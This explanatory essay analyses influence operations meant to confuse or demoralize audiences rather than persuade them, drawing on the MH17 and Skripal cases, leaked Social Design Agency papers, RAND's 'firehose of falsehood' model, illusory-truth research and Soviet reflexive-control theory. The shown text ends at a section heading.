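# AI-enabled operations that confuse and demoralize people instead of persuading them

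## How confusing or disheartening people differs from persuading them

An influence operation is an organized effort, often with a hidden sponsor, to change what an audience thinks, feels or does. Most discussion of these operations concerns persuasion, where the sponsor wants people to accept a claim or back a candidate or policy. Some operations can succeed without winning such support, by leaving people unsure what is true, doubtful that they could find out, or convinced that acting is pointless. The material may be disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose, or it may be accurate. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video on request, has made both kinds cheap to produce.

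The Russian response to the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 is a standard example from before generative AI. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down the airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in October 2015 that the missile came from a Buk surface-to-air system. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing, according to the Dutch government's *European Court of Human Rights* (2025).

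Russian officials offered other, contradictory explanations for the downing of MH17. *MH17, Episode 2 Guide* (2019), by the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, lists a Ukrainian fighter jet, a Ukrainian anti-aircraft missile, and both at once, as well as the suggestion that the real target was Vladimir Putin's plane. Aric Toler's *The Kremlin's Shifting, Self-Contradicting Narratives on MH17* (2018) reports that officials had abandoned every claim from the defence ministry's press conference of 21 July 2014 except one, that a Ukrainian Buk missile had been fired from near the village of Zaroshchenske. In June 2015, according to the American broadcaster VOA, Russia's Investigative Committee announced that it had "proof" of an attack by a Ukrainian air force jet. Almaz-Antey, the Russian maker of the Buk, had just argued publicly that a Buk had brought the plane down. The World's *What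 really hit MH17* (2016) says the authorities seemed to be backing both theories at once.

Conflicting Russian accounts could have an effect even if nobody believed any one of them. A reader who rejected each account might still find the affair murky and put off judging it. Another might decide that the truth would never come out and stop following the news. Denial can also do harm without convincing anyone. The court held Russia responsible for the added suffering that its continued denial and its obstruction of the investigations caused the victims' families. The accounts could also persuade people in the ordinary way. They conflict over the weapon but agree about the culprit, so a person could conclude that the Ukrainians were somehow responsible without ever choosing between a jet and a missile.

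### Definitions and a small model

Telling these outcomes apart takes some exact terms.

- **Persuasion** moves belief from one account of a matter to another.
- A **confusion operation** is an influence operation that succeeds if its audience becomes less certain about a matter, whichever account people end up favouring.
- A **demoralization operation** is an influence operation that succeeds if its audience comes to think that effort or resistance is not worth its cost.
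- **Epistemic helplessness** is the belief that one cannot find out what is true, together with giving up the attempt. It is a condition of people, which an operation may try to bring about and which may also arise with no operation at all.

Suppose a person divides belief among three accounts of the crash. In information theory, entropy measures how spread out that belief is. If *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the shares of belief, the entropy in bits is −(*b*₁ log₂ *b*₁ + *b*₂ log₂ *b*₂ + *b*₃ log₂ *b*₃). It is zero when the person is certain of one account and rises to a maximum of 1.58 when they believe all three equally.

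| State of belief | Russian Buk | Ukrainian Buk | Ukrainian jet | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.92 |
| Persuaded | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.92 |
| Halfway to persuaded | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.37 |
| Confused | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.58 |

Confusion raises entropy, which measures how evenly an audience's belief is spread across competing accounts. Full persuasion changes which account the audience believes most but leaves entropy unchanged. Partial persuasion also raises entropy, so researchers cannot use a single survey to distinguish a confused audience from one that is changing its mind.

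The result also depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities. If the two Ukrainian accounts are merged, beliefs shift between the first and last rows from 80 percent blaming the Russian side to 67 percent blaming Ukraine, while entropy rises only from 0.72 to 0.92 bits. The same shift counts as confusion about the weapon but as persuasion about who was responsible. Contradictory stories alone are therefore weak evidence that a sponsor has given up on being believed.

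An operation can demoralize people without changing what they believe about the crash. A person acts when *p*, their estimate of the chance of success, multiplied by the benefit of success is greater than the burden of trying. If a victim's relative who is deciding whether to keep campaigning for a trial puts the benefit at 100 and the burden at 20 on the same scale, the relative will continue as long as *p* is above 0.2. Lowering *p* from 0.3 to 0.15 stops the campaigning, although the relative is as sure as ever about who fired the missile. An equal fall from 0.9 to 0.75 does not change what the relative does. Average shifts in mood are therefore a poor guide to behaviour, because the effect depends on how many people are close to their threshold. An operation can also demoralize people by making the burden seem greater or the benefit seem smaller, and the definition covers those methods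 too.

Helplessness depends on a different quantity, the person's estimate *q* of the chance that checking would settle the question. People check when *q* times the value of an answer exceeds the effort of looking, so they stop if *q* falls far enough. Being helpless means both not checking and expecting that checking probably wouldn't settle the question. Someone who skips a check because the subject is dull, but who could find the answer in an hour if it mattered, is not helpless.

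An operation that only confuses people gives them a motive to undo the confusion by checking what is true. A person with beliefs of 80, 10 and 10 percent already has an 80 percent chance of being right, so a check that works adds 20 points. For a person with equal beliefs, who has a one-in-three chance, the same check adds 67 points, more than three times as much. If *q* was 0.6 to begin with, it would have to fall to 0.18 for checking to seem as unrewarding as it did before the confusion. Such an operation should therefore last best where checking is difficult or where people have also lost faith in checking. This calculation assumes an idealized reasoner, and experiments on trust are needed to show whether real audiences behave this way.

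Distraction and polarization are easy to mistake for confusion or demoralization. Distraction shifts attention and can leave every quantity in the model unchanged. People who spend the week on a celebrity scandal may stop thinking about MH17 without changing their beliefs about it. Polarization drives groups apart, often while individuals grow more certain. Imagine that half a population holds the beliefs in the first row of the table and half holds those in the second. The average is 45, 45 and 10 percent, with an entropy of 1.37 bits, although no individual's entropy is above 0.92 bits. A pollster who looks only at national totals would mistake this division for confusion.

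Healthy scepticism is harder to distinguish from confusion because it can also increase uncertainty. A sceptic who learns that a trusted photograph was doctored should become less sure. But sceptics still respond to evidence. They doubt weak sources more than strong ones, keep checking, and accept a good answer. Psychologists would say they have high discernment, meaning they are good at telling true items from false ones. Someone who has merely become suspicious shows a changed response bias, a general tendency to judge items false whatever their quality. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes two ways a society full of synthetic media can fail: credulity, where people believe convincing fabrications, and cynicism, where they believe nothing, including true evidence. Advice to "trust nothing" counters credulity by making people cynical.

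### Arendt and learned helplessness

The idea that lies can work without being believed is much older than social media. Its best-known statement comes from a 1974 interview that the political theorist Hannah Arendt gave to the French jurist Roger Errera. Arendt said that if everybody always lies to you, "nobody believes anything any longer", including the lies. Lies have to change with circumstances, so a lying government must keep rewriting its own history, and its people hear a series of incompatible stories. Arendt held that such a people loses the capacity to act, think and judge.

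In the terms of the model, Arendt treats three changes as one: belief spreads out, *q* falls and *p* falls. These changes may well occur together under a dictatorship that controls the courts and the press, but they need not elsewhere. For example, a person can be confused about a crash and still sue the airline, or know exactly what happened and see no use in suing anyone. Arendt's lifetime of studying totalitarian rule is a good reason to take the sequence seriously, but she did not measure it.

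In 1967 the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier studied helplessness by giving dogs electric shocks in a harness. Some dogs could end the shocks by pressing a panel. Each of these dogs had a partner that received the same shocks but could not stop them, and a third group received none. The experimenters later placed all the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had lacked control failed to escape, while the others generally learned to jump. Because both shocked groups had received the same shocks, the experimenters attributed the difference to control and concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered.

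Later work revised this theory twice. In 1978 Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale adapted it to humans, who vary widely in how they react to the same failure. They argued that the reaction depends on whether people blame themselves or the situation, whether they expect the cause to last, and whether they think it affects everything or only the task at hand. In 2016 Maier and Seligman reviewed fifty years of research, drawing on newer neuroscience, and reversed the original theory. They concluded that passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged bad events, and that animals learn they have control, which inhibits the passivity.

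Experiments on shocked dogs are weak evidence about newspaper readers, so the research is useful here mainly as a source of better questions. The 1978 revision raises the question of how far a loss of faith in checking spreads, since a reader who thinks nobody will ever sort out MH17 is much less affected than one who thinks nobody can sort out anything. The 2016 revision shifts attention to practice at finding things out, because an experience of control may protect people better than a warning does. It also gives a reason to measure belief and behaviour separately, since people might stop checking from exhaustion without concluding that checking is futile.

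### Inferring what the operators wanted

The definitions depend on what would count as success, so classifying an operation requires knowing the sponsor's aim. Ben Nimmo, a researcher of influence operations, illustrates the difficulty in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020) with a street event that Russian trolls had promoted. People turned up, and there was no violence. Without knowing what the trolls wanted, nobody can tell whether the operation succeeded because people came or fell short because the event stayed peaceful.

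Contradictory output has at least three possible explanations. A single office may have planned the contradictions in order to confuse. Rival agencies or contractors may each have pushed a favourite story, with nobody reconciling them. Or hurried people may have said whatever answered the day's criticism and forgotten it by the next week. Each explanation would leave somewhat different traces, and the MH17 record is mixed. The Investigative Committee and Almaz-Antey were separate bodies with separate interests, which fits rivalry. But the defence ministry contradicted itself at one press conference, which rivalry between institutions cannot explain. Officials then dropped most of that day's claims, while a planner who wanted maximum confusion would have had reason to keep repeating them all. The ministry had also presented altered satellite images, as Toler relates, and people don't usually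 forge evidence for a story unless they want it believed. It is safest to call the accounts confusing, because calling them a confusion operation requires evidence of a plan.

Analysts often don't establish whether an operator intended to confuse people. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) says that audiences may stop believing any source, an outcome "which various adversaries consider an end in itself". It supports this with a 1985 interview in which the Soviet defector Yuri Bezmenov described Moscow's goal as leaving people unable to reach sensible conclusions despite abundant information. One man's recollection of another era is little evidence of what any operator intends today. RAND's term "firehose of falsehood" refers to propaganda that is high in volume, fast, repetitive and indifferent to truth and consistency. It describes what operators produce, so it doesn't establish their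 intent either.

There is better evidence for one Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations company that specializes in election campaigns. SDA helped run Doppelganger, a campaign that imitated the websites of real newspapers and broadcasters. When American prosecutors moved to seize 32 of the campaign's domains, they attached translations of SDA's own papers to the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024). In the affidavit, an FBI agent says that the Russian Presidential Administration directed the work.

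Those papers mix different goals. For American audiences, SDA planned a campaign around the view that the United States should look after its domestic problems instead of "wasting money in Ukraine", which is plain persuasion. A project for Germany and France aimed to "escalate internal tensions", which is closer to polarization. A 2024 plan for Ukraine explicitly included demoralization. It aimed to make public opinion favourable to Russia's war aims, and its four main subject areas were undermining the military and political leadership, discord among elites, loss of morale in the armed forces, and discord in the population.

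Other leaked papers look similar. The German research centre CeMAS found that SDA's aims for Germany included strengthening the far-right party AfD, weakening support for Ukraine, and spreading fear of the future. A newer leak covers SDA's operations throughout 2025 and its plans for 2026, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. It includes an internal report on an effort to discredit Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, with a false story about luxury property abroad, which could work only if people believed it. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty describes this in *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*.

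The written goals just listed include persuasion, division and low morale, but not leaving people unable to tell what is true. The idea that this contractor sought confusion as an end in itself rests largely on what outsiders infer from its output. They may be right, since a firm can value an effect it never writes down, and discord and distrust would probably leave many people less certain. But the documents provide stronger evidence that the contractor aimed to demoralize people.

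SDA's measures of success warrant even more caution. For a commenting campaign on social media, its indicators were 1,000 comments a day per country and 60,000 a month for France and Germany together. Those figures count what staff produced and would be the same even if nobody had read the comments. SDA also tracked trends in public opinion on internal dashboards. The FBI agent took this to be a measure of effectiveness, but a trend in opinion does not show what caused it. The company collected negative coverage of its work as well. One internal paper summarized 15 publications about the campaign by Meta, *Le Monde*, *The Washington Post* and others, and opened with the claim that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project".

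Exposure was thus useful to SDA, whatever its effect on the campaign. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) examined more than 3,000 leaked SDA documents and concluded that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact and that SDA had exploited the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. CeMAS also found that the company systematically exaggerated its reach to clients, so its planning papers are also sales documents. A contractor that promises to destabilize Germany may intend to do so, or may just be using language its customer likes. SDA also faced pressure from above to produce stories constantly. Its head, Ilya Gambashidze, noted after one meeting, "They are expecting fake news from us every day." Meeting that demand could produce many contradictory stories without anyone intending the contradictions.

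### A true report from an enemy

The definitions do not neatly fit every case. During a war, for example, a hostile state might use accounts that pose as local residents to circulate an accurate report that a city's damaged power station will stay out of service all winter. Its aim is to make people give up on defending the city.

The report is not disinformation unless it misleads by omission. The effort to spread it is still an influence operation, and a demoralization operation, because its sponsor succeeds if residents decide that resistance is not worthwhile. A local journalist who publishes the same facts so that families can prepare is not running an operation. The label depends on whether there is an organized effort and what it aims to do, which readers cannot tell from the text alone. SDA's planners understood the value of accurate material, and one of their American proposals called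 for "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information", along with constant repetition that the official media would never report it. Repeating that claim affects *q* by telling people that they cannot check the information where they usually would.

The enemy can succeed whether or not the residents end up worse off. Suppose a volunteer in the city's defence, like the campaigner above, carries on as long as *p* is over 0.2, and starts at 0.3. The report lowers the volunteer's estimate to 0.15, and the volunteer quits. If all the available evidence supports 0.15, the volunteer had been too hopeful and now has a more accurate view, even though it came from an enemy. But if the report leaves out that generators are on their way from abroad, and the full evidence supports 0.3, then a selection of true facts has produced a false estimate.

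A fact-checker who checks every line of the report will find nothing to correct in either case. Supplying the missing information about the generators helps in the second case, and revealing who is behind the accounts may also help. Suppressing the report would be a poor response in both cases, since residents who later found out would have reason to doubt the next official statement too. Resilience here means the capacity of a person or society to keep forming accurate beliefs and acting on them during an operation, and to recover afterwards. It does not require staying optimistic, so a volunteer who quits because of an accurate estimate has not failed at it.

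## The firehose of falsehood

The phrase "firehose of falsehood" comes from a short paper that RAND, an American policy research organization, published in July 2016. In *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, Paul and Matthews (2016) tried to explain why Russian propaganda seemed to succeed while breaking the usual rules of persuasion. Western governments generally advise their communicators to be truthful, credible and consistent, but Russian outlets and officials did not reliably follow any of these rules.

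Paul and Matthews identified four features of the Russian approach: it used many channels at high volume; it was fast, continuous and repetitive; it had no commitment to truth; and it had no commitment to consistency. They searched the psychology literature for findings that might explain why each feature works, but ran no experiments themselves, so their argument depends on how well those findings apply to Russian propaganda.

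### Volume, speed and repetition

A former paid commenter described working 12-hour shifts with a daily quota of 135 comments, each at least 200 characters long. RT, the Russian state's international broadcaster, had a budget of more than $300 million a year, and dozens of other news sites carried Russian material while hiding or downplaying their ties to Russia.

Paul and Matthews explain why many channels would help by citing experiments that the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty published in 1981 and 1987. Several speakers who each gave a different argument were more persuasive than a single speaker who gave all of those arguments, or several speakers who all gave the same one. Harkins and Petty concluded that listeners think more about what separate speakers say because they assume the speakers have separate perspectives. The advantage disappeared when listeners learned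 that the speakers had worked together as a committee.

An operation that hides its sponsor benefits when readers assume its sources are independent. Exposing the sponsor may not remove that benefit, because readers often overlook a shared origin even when they could see it. Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil reported in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019) that people were about as confident in a claim when several articles relied on one original source as when each article had its own.

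Paul and Matthews argue that speed matters because people tend to accept the first version of events they hear and favour it over later ones. Propagandists who don't check facts can publish first. The support for the claim that people favour the first version is a handbook chapter on persuasion, while there is far more evidence on repetition.

In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked college students to rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated across sessions and others appeared only once. One false item was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies." The students rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones whether or not they were true, according to *That’s just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of what psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier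 to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

Later research supports the effect but suggests it is somewhat smaller than previously estimated. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for a pattern of suspiciously large effects in small studies, they found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings.) This means a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An earlier meta-analysis of research up to 2006 had put the effect between 0.39 and 0.50.

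Repetition increases belief, with diminishing returns. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth kept rising, but the second encounter added the most and later ones added progressively less. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people at delays ranging from none to a month. Participants rated the truth of repeated statements at 4.52 on average, against 4.14 for new ones, and the gap narrowed as the delay grew. The thousandth copy of a claim therefore probably adds very little to the belief of someone who has seen the others, though it may reach someone who hasn't.

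*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* leaves open how far results from trivia carry over to propaganda. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* is a closer test, and it found the effect even for claims that went against what participants already accepted. Paul and Matthews write that repetition helps even preposterous stories, but Ye and colleagues report that it did not reliably help extremely implausible statements. Familiarity can also make people like something more or think it more important, and most experiments don't separate that from an effect on how true it seems, according to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026).

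### Falsehood and contradiction

As Paul and Matthews acknowledge, Russian propaganda often contains a good deal of truth, but its makers also invent events and misquote people. In 2014 a social media campaign described a chemical explosion in Louisiana that never happened. RT cited the blogger Eliot Higgins, who later founded Bellingcat, as suggesting that Syrian rebels had carried out the chemical attacks of August 2013. Higgins had concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

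Paul and Matthews give several reasons why such material might work even when people have grounds to reject it. People tend to forget where they heard something, so a claim from a distrusted source can gain influence over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. A claim can also keep influencing people's reasoning after it is retracted. In courtroom simulations, people found witnesses more credible when the witnesses gave more details, even trivial ones. Viewers may also trust a programme because it looks like news.

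The finding about retracted claims has held up, but the effect is small. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020). They found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of false information, but the remaining effect was a correlation of only about 0.05. Paul and Matthews therefore seem too pessimistic when they write that refutations are "seldom effective". The wording of a correction also matters, since Ye and colleagues describe research in which labelling a claim "false" eliminated the illusory truth effect, while labelling it as disputed by fact-checkers did little.

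One would expect inconsistency to hurt a propagandist more than any other feature of the firehose, and Paul and Matthews accept that it can. They cite a 2004 study by René Ziegler and colleagues to show that inconsistent messages from one source persuade less when people scrutinize them. But they also cite a 2013 study by Taly Reich and Zakary Tormala, which found that a source who changes position can be more persuasive than one who doesn't, if there seems to be a good reason for the change. The audience may assume that the speaker has learned something or thought harder.

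That could excuse a broadcaster who updates a story, but it doesn't fit well with a defence ministry that offers incompatible stories at one press conference, as happened after MH17. None of the experiments that Paul and Matthews cite on inconsistency tested whether several conflicting falsehoods make people less sure of the truth, as confusion requires. A suitable experiment would give one group only a true account, a second group the true account plus one false account repeated several times, and a third group the true account plus several false accounts that contradict one another. The second and third groups would read the same amount of false material. Everyone would then report how sure they were of the true account, and comparing the second and third groups would show what contradiction adds to repetition.

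The nearest evidence comes from research on repetition. Ye and colleagues describe an argument by the psychologists Udry and Barber that repeated statements seem truer only if they agree in meaning, so statements that mention the same things but connect them inconsistently do not reinforce one another. If that is right, hearing a story blaming a Ukrainian missile would not make a story blaming a Ukrainian jet more believable, but hearing both could still make people more likely to believe that Ukraine was to blame.

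### Persuasion or confusion

Paul and Matthews say the Russian approach both persuades people directly and causes "obfuscation, confusion, and the disruption or diminution of truthful reporting". Nearly all the psychology they cite is about persuasion. Agreement among sources, repetition, vivid detail and the look of a news programme all make a claim more believable. They support the claim about confusion mainly with a plausible argument that a large volume of messages uses up people's attention and overwhelms competing messages with disagreement. In a talk that December, covered in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Paul added that people who become generally distrustful discount trustworthy sources too.

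Later retellings tend to stress confusion. The Florida public broadcaster WGCU interviewed Matthews in February 2026 for *The 'Firehose of Falsehood Propaganda Model' that overwhelms facts with fiction* (2026). In its introduction to the programme, WGCU said the technique creates confusion and gets people to tune out. The original paper had the least experimental support for those effects.

Persuasion and confusion can also work against each other. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Russia carried out an attack. A newspaper reports that it did and RT reports that it didn't. The reader thinks the newspaper gets such questions right 90 percent of the time and RT 60 percent. If their errors are independent, the reader should put the odds of Russian guilt at (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6), or 6 to 1, a probability of 86 percent. The table shows what happens to that probability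 if RT's contradictions then damage the reader's trust.

| Situation | Trust in newspaper | Trust in RT | Belief in Russian guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contradictions | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Only RT loses trust | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Both lose trust | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Once the reader thinks RT is right only 50 percent of the time, its claims no longer count as evidence either way. If RT alone loses trust, its contradictions backfire and the reader becomes surer of Russian guilt. If the reader also comes to trust the newspaper less, belief in Russian guilt falls a long way, although RT can no longer persuade this reader of anything. That suits a sponsor who only wants doubt, but not one who will later need the reader to believe something specific, such as that Ukraine is preparing a chemical attack. The result therefore depends heavily on whether distrust spreads from unreliable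 sources to reliable ones, which experiments on repetition cannot settle.

The two effects conflict less when they fall on different people. Loyal viewers at home might accept each new version while foreign readers give up on the subject.

### The Skripal poisoning

The model can be compared with news coverage of the poisoning of Sergey Skripal. On 4 March 2018, Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia were found incapacitated on a bench in Salisbury, England. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, identified the poison as Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union, and accused Russia. *Weaponising news*, a King's College London study by Ramsay and Robertshaw, examined how RT and the Russian state news agency Sputnik covered the affair in English.

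Their software collected 5,238 articles that the two outlets published between 4 and 31 March and flagged those containing words such as "Skripal" or "Novichok". The researchers checked these by hand and kept 735. They read the articles in order and assigned a code to each new explanation of the poisoning or of the motives of the people and governments involved. They identified 138 distinct narratives.

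Only some of the 138 narratives were about who poisoned the Skripals. Eleven blamed Russia and came mostly from Western officials and critics of Russia. Of the remaining 127, only 16 concerned what had happened to the Skripals and 20 concerned the nerve agent. The largest group, 32 narratives, dealt with the response of Britain and its allies, and included claims that they were acting out of hysteria or hatred of Russia.

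People in RT and Sputnik articles made starkly contradictory claims, including that the Novichok programme had never existed, that Russia had destroyed its stocks, that somebody might have stolen the poison, and that it was definitely not Novichok. But the two outlets did not give every claim equal space. Ramsay and Robertshaw recorded 1,320 instances of a narrative in an article, excluding narratives of Russian guilt. Narratives about the nerve agent and the events in Salisbury, together with outright conspiracy theories, made up 207 of these, or about 16 percent. The claim that Russia was offering to cooperate and the West was refusing appeared in 248 articles, and the claim that there was no evidence against Russia appeared in 182. Together, these two claims made up about a third of the instances.

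Those two claims are compatible. Sputnik ran the one about cooperation in 135 articles without attributing it to anyone, most often in a stock paragraph near the end. In an article for the Canadian journalism site J-Source, Ramsay called the full list of narratives contradictory nonsense, united only by the assumption that the Russian state was innocent. But when the claims are weighted by how often readers would have seen them, the coverage looks more like one steady defence, repeated often, with some odd theories that appeared less frequently. This pattern fits an attempt to persuade at least as well as an attempt to confuse.

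The coverage also departs from the RAND model on speed. RT and Sputnik published nothing about the Skripals on the day they were found, one article the next day, 40 in the first week, and 241 in the second week, after Theresa May's accusation. Paul and Matthews describe propagandists who establish the first impression, but here the outlets were mostly responding to a first impression that others had established.

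Some of the variety had ordinary causes. RT and Sputnik took several theories from British and American media, including the suggestion that someone planted the poison in Yulia Skripal's luggage. A Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, complained that the British treated a statement by anybody with a Russian passport as Moscow's official theory. RT's editors may also have had some latitude. The University of Manchester's *toxin in the system* (2018) describes RT as the state-aligned broadcaster that best captures the official line and is also the most likely to allow departures from it.

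Ramsay and Robertshaw studied articles, so their counts do not measure whether readers became less certain. British news outlets rarely copied the material, although they extensively covered provocative statements by senior Russian officials. Readers could also find Russian coverage through search engines. *#PutinAtWar*, by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, reports that three RT and Sputnik articles appeared on the first page of a Google search limited to the previous week. Britain and more than 20 allies expelled Russian diplomats within weeks of the poisoning. The narratives evidently did not paralyse those governments, although governments can draw on intelligence that newspaper readers lack.

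### Explaining a success that nobody measured

The RAND paper also does not report any measurement of what audiences believed before and after exposure. Its abstract refers to the "surprising success" of the Russian model, though in the text Paul and Matthews write more cautiously that Russia "seems to have enjoyed some success". They support this with facts about output, such as budgets and comment quotas, and with RT's own claim to more than a billion page views, which they treat with some suspicion. The paper may therefore be using psychology to explain a success that did not happen.

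"The Russian 'Firehose of Falsehood' Propaganda Model" draws on literature broad enough to have explained a failure too. If Russian propaganda had clearly failed, Ziegler's work on inconsistent messages would have been a natural explanation. Russia's continued use of these methods also doesn't show that they worked, since making things up costs little and the officials who pay for propaganda often cannot measure its effects either.

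In fairness, Paul and Matthews promised less than this. Their subtitle is "Why It Might Work and Options to Counter It", and they conclude only that the features have "the potential to be highly effective". A government facing an unfamiliar technique cannot wait for field trials, and findings about how people judge claims are a sensible place to start. Two months later, RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016), a commentary for a general audience, again inferred the effect from laboratory psychology.

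This answer is good on repetition, because the effect has survived a decade of further testing. It is much weaker on confusion, which the cited experiments mostly did not measure. It also doesn't establish how the four features combine, because most of the experiments varied one or two things at a time, when nothing else was undermining the source. In real propaganda, the contradictions could cancel some of what the repetition gains, or readers might never notice them because they see only a small part of the output.

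### Domestic politicians

Journalists soon applied the label to politicians in their own countries, above all to Donald Trump. *The Washington Post*'s fact-checkers counted 30,573 false or misleading claims in his first term, an average of 21 a day. The label therefore fits the volume and repetition of his claims and his disregard for accuracy. It fits badly on disguised sources, because Trump speaks under his own name. People who know the messages come from one man have little reason to treat them as independent opinions, unless they also hear them from supporters and friendly media. On inconsistency, the label fits only in part. Trump has claimed for years that he won the 2020 election, and repeating one story is ordinary persuasion.

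Paul and Matthews thought it "unclear how inconsistency accumulates for a single prominent figure". They gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who first denied and later admitted that the soldiers who appeared in Crimea without insignia were Russian. They expected such reversals to hurt his credibility, but noted that people who already expect politicians to lie might not hold it against him.

Politicians have also used the term to accuse their opponents. During Indonesia's 2019 election, President Joko Widodo cited the firehose model when he accused his rival's campaign team of spreading hateful propaganda with help from foreign consultants. Applying the label to a campaign is not evidence that it had foreign help.

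## Reflexive control

Reflexive control is a Soviet and Russian theory of feeding an opponent selected information so that the opponent freely makes the decision one wants. "Reflexive" here refers to reflecting on someone else's thinking. Soviet scientists and officers developed the theory, mostly with enemy commanders in mind, whereas the firehose of falsehood is an American description of Russian propaganda.

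Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist who later moved to the United States, began developing the theory of reflexive control in the 1960s, soon after Soviet authorities stopped condemning cybernetics, the science of controlling complex systems, as a pseudoscience. Chotikul's *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (1986) argues that cybernetics gave the theory its formal shape. According to Klarić and Mandić's *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, Lefebvre defined reflexive control in 1967 as a process in which one party transfers the grounds for a decision to another. Major General M. D. Ionov was among the first officers to take up the idea. When he began writing about it in the 1970s, he called it "control of the enemy" because Soviet military encyclopedias did not list the newer term.

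Many Western accounts of reflexive control draw on the American military analyst Timothy Thomas. His *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004) defines it as giving someone "specially prepared information to incline him to voluntarily make the predetermined decision" that the initiator wants. In a basketball feint, for example, the player with the ball leans left to mislead the defender, who reasonably takes the lean as a sign of where the player is going and steps that way. The player then goes right.

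### The filter and the degrees of reflex

Anyone who plants evidence has to know how the opponent will interpret it. In a Russian army journal in 1995, Colonel S. Leonenko described a "filter" of concepts, knowledge and experience that helps a commander separate useful information from useless and true from false. He thought the main task of reflexive control was to find the weak link in the filter and exploit it.

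The weak link may be a rule that usually works. An officer who has often watched a neighbouring army gather for exercises and go home will tend to treat the next gathering as an exercise. The officer can't drop the rule, because treating every exercise as an invasion would soon exhaust the officer's own army. Jelmar de Kievit, an officer in the Netherlands Marine Corps, argues in the journal *Militaire Spectator* that Russia exploited this expectation when its officials described troop build-ups as training before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

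Leonenko also used a "degree of reflex" to grade how far each side thinks about the other's thinking. Side A has degree zero if it acts without considering side B, degree one if it models B but assumes that B is not considering A, and degree two if B has degree one and A takes that into account.

Suppose an attacker can cross a river by a north or south bridge, and the defender has one reserve unit, which can guard only one bridge. The road to the north bridge is slightly shorter for the attacker. The defender's barracks are beside the south bridge.

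| Attacker's degree | What the attacker assumes about the defender | Where the attacker crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | North, because the road is shorter |
| 1 | The defender gives no thought to the attacker and stays by the barracks | North, because the reserve should be in the south |
| 2 | The defender expects the attacker to take the shorter road | South, because the reserve should be in the north |

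The second-degree attacker can also encourage the defender's mistake, for example by parking fuel trucks near the north bridge, where the defender's scouts will see them. This turns prediction into reflexive control, because the attacker has given the defender a reason for a decision that the defender will regard as their own.

Thomas writes that the side with the highest degree of reflex has the best chance of winning, but the example suggests that overestimating how much an opponent thinks can be as harmful as underestimating it. If the defender never thinks about the attacker, the reserve is still beside its barracks at the south bridge, where the second-degree attacker meets it. An observer can't tell from the choice of bridge how the attacker reasoned, since attackers of degree zero and degree one both go north.

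In 1999 F. Chausov, a Russian naval captain, tried to quantify this gamble by measuring risk as the difference between the result a commander expects from an action and the worst result it could bring. If 90 percent of the force would get across an unguarded bridge and 40 percent across a guarded one, the risk is 50 percentage points. An attacker who chooses between the two bridges by tossing a coin gets 65 percent across on average, whichever one the defender guards. Trying to predict which bridge the defender will guard is therefore better than tossing a coin only if the prediction is right more than half the time.

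Lefebvre devised an algebra to keep track of these layers, and Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017), in *Multi-layer Analysis of IoT-based Systems*, give a readable version. *T* is the physical situation, which here means the river, the roads and the troops. If *x* is the attacker and *y* the defender, *Tx* is the attacker's picture of the situation and *Ty* is the defender's. Each further letter adds an observer, so *Tyx* is the attacker's picture of the defender's picture. When only the attacker thinks about the other side's view, the whole system is:

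*T* + *Tx* + *Ty* + *Tyx* = *T*(1 + *x* + *y* + *yx*)

The attacker uses *Tyx* to decide where to park the trucks, and the sight of them changes *Ty*. If the defender then works out what the attacker believes, *Tyxy* is added to the sum. These terms show who has a picture of whom, but not whether that picture is accurate, which determines who wins at the bridge.

### Komov's list

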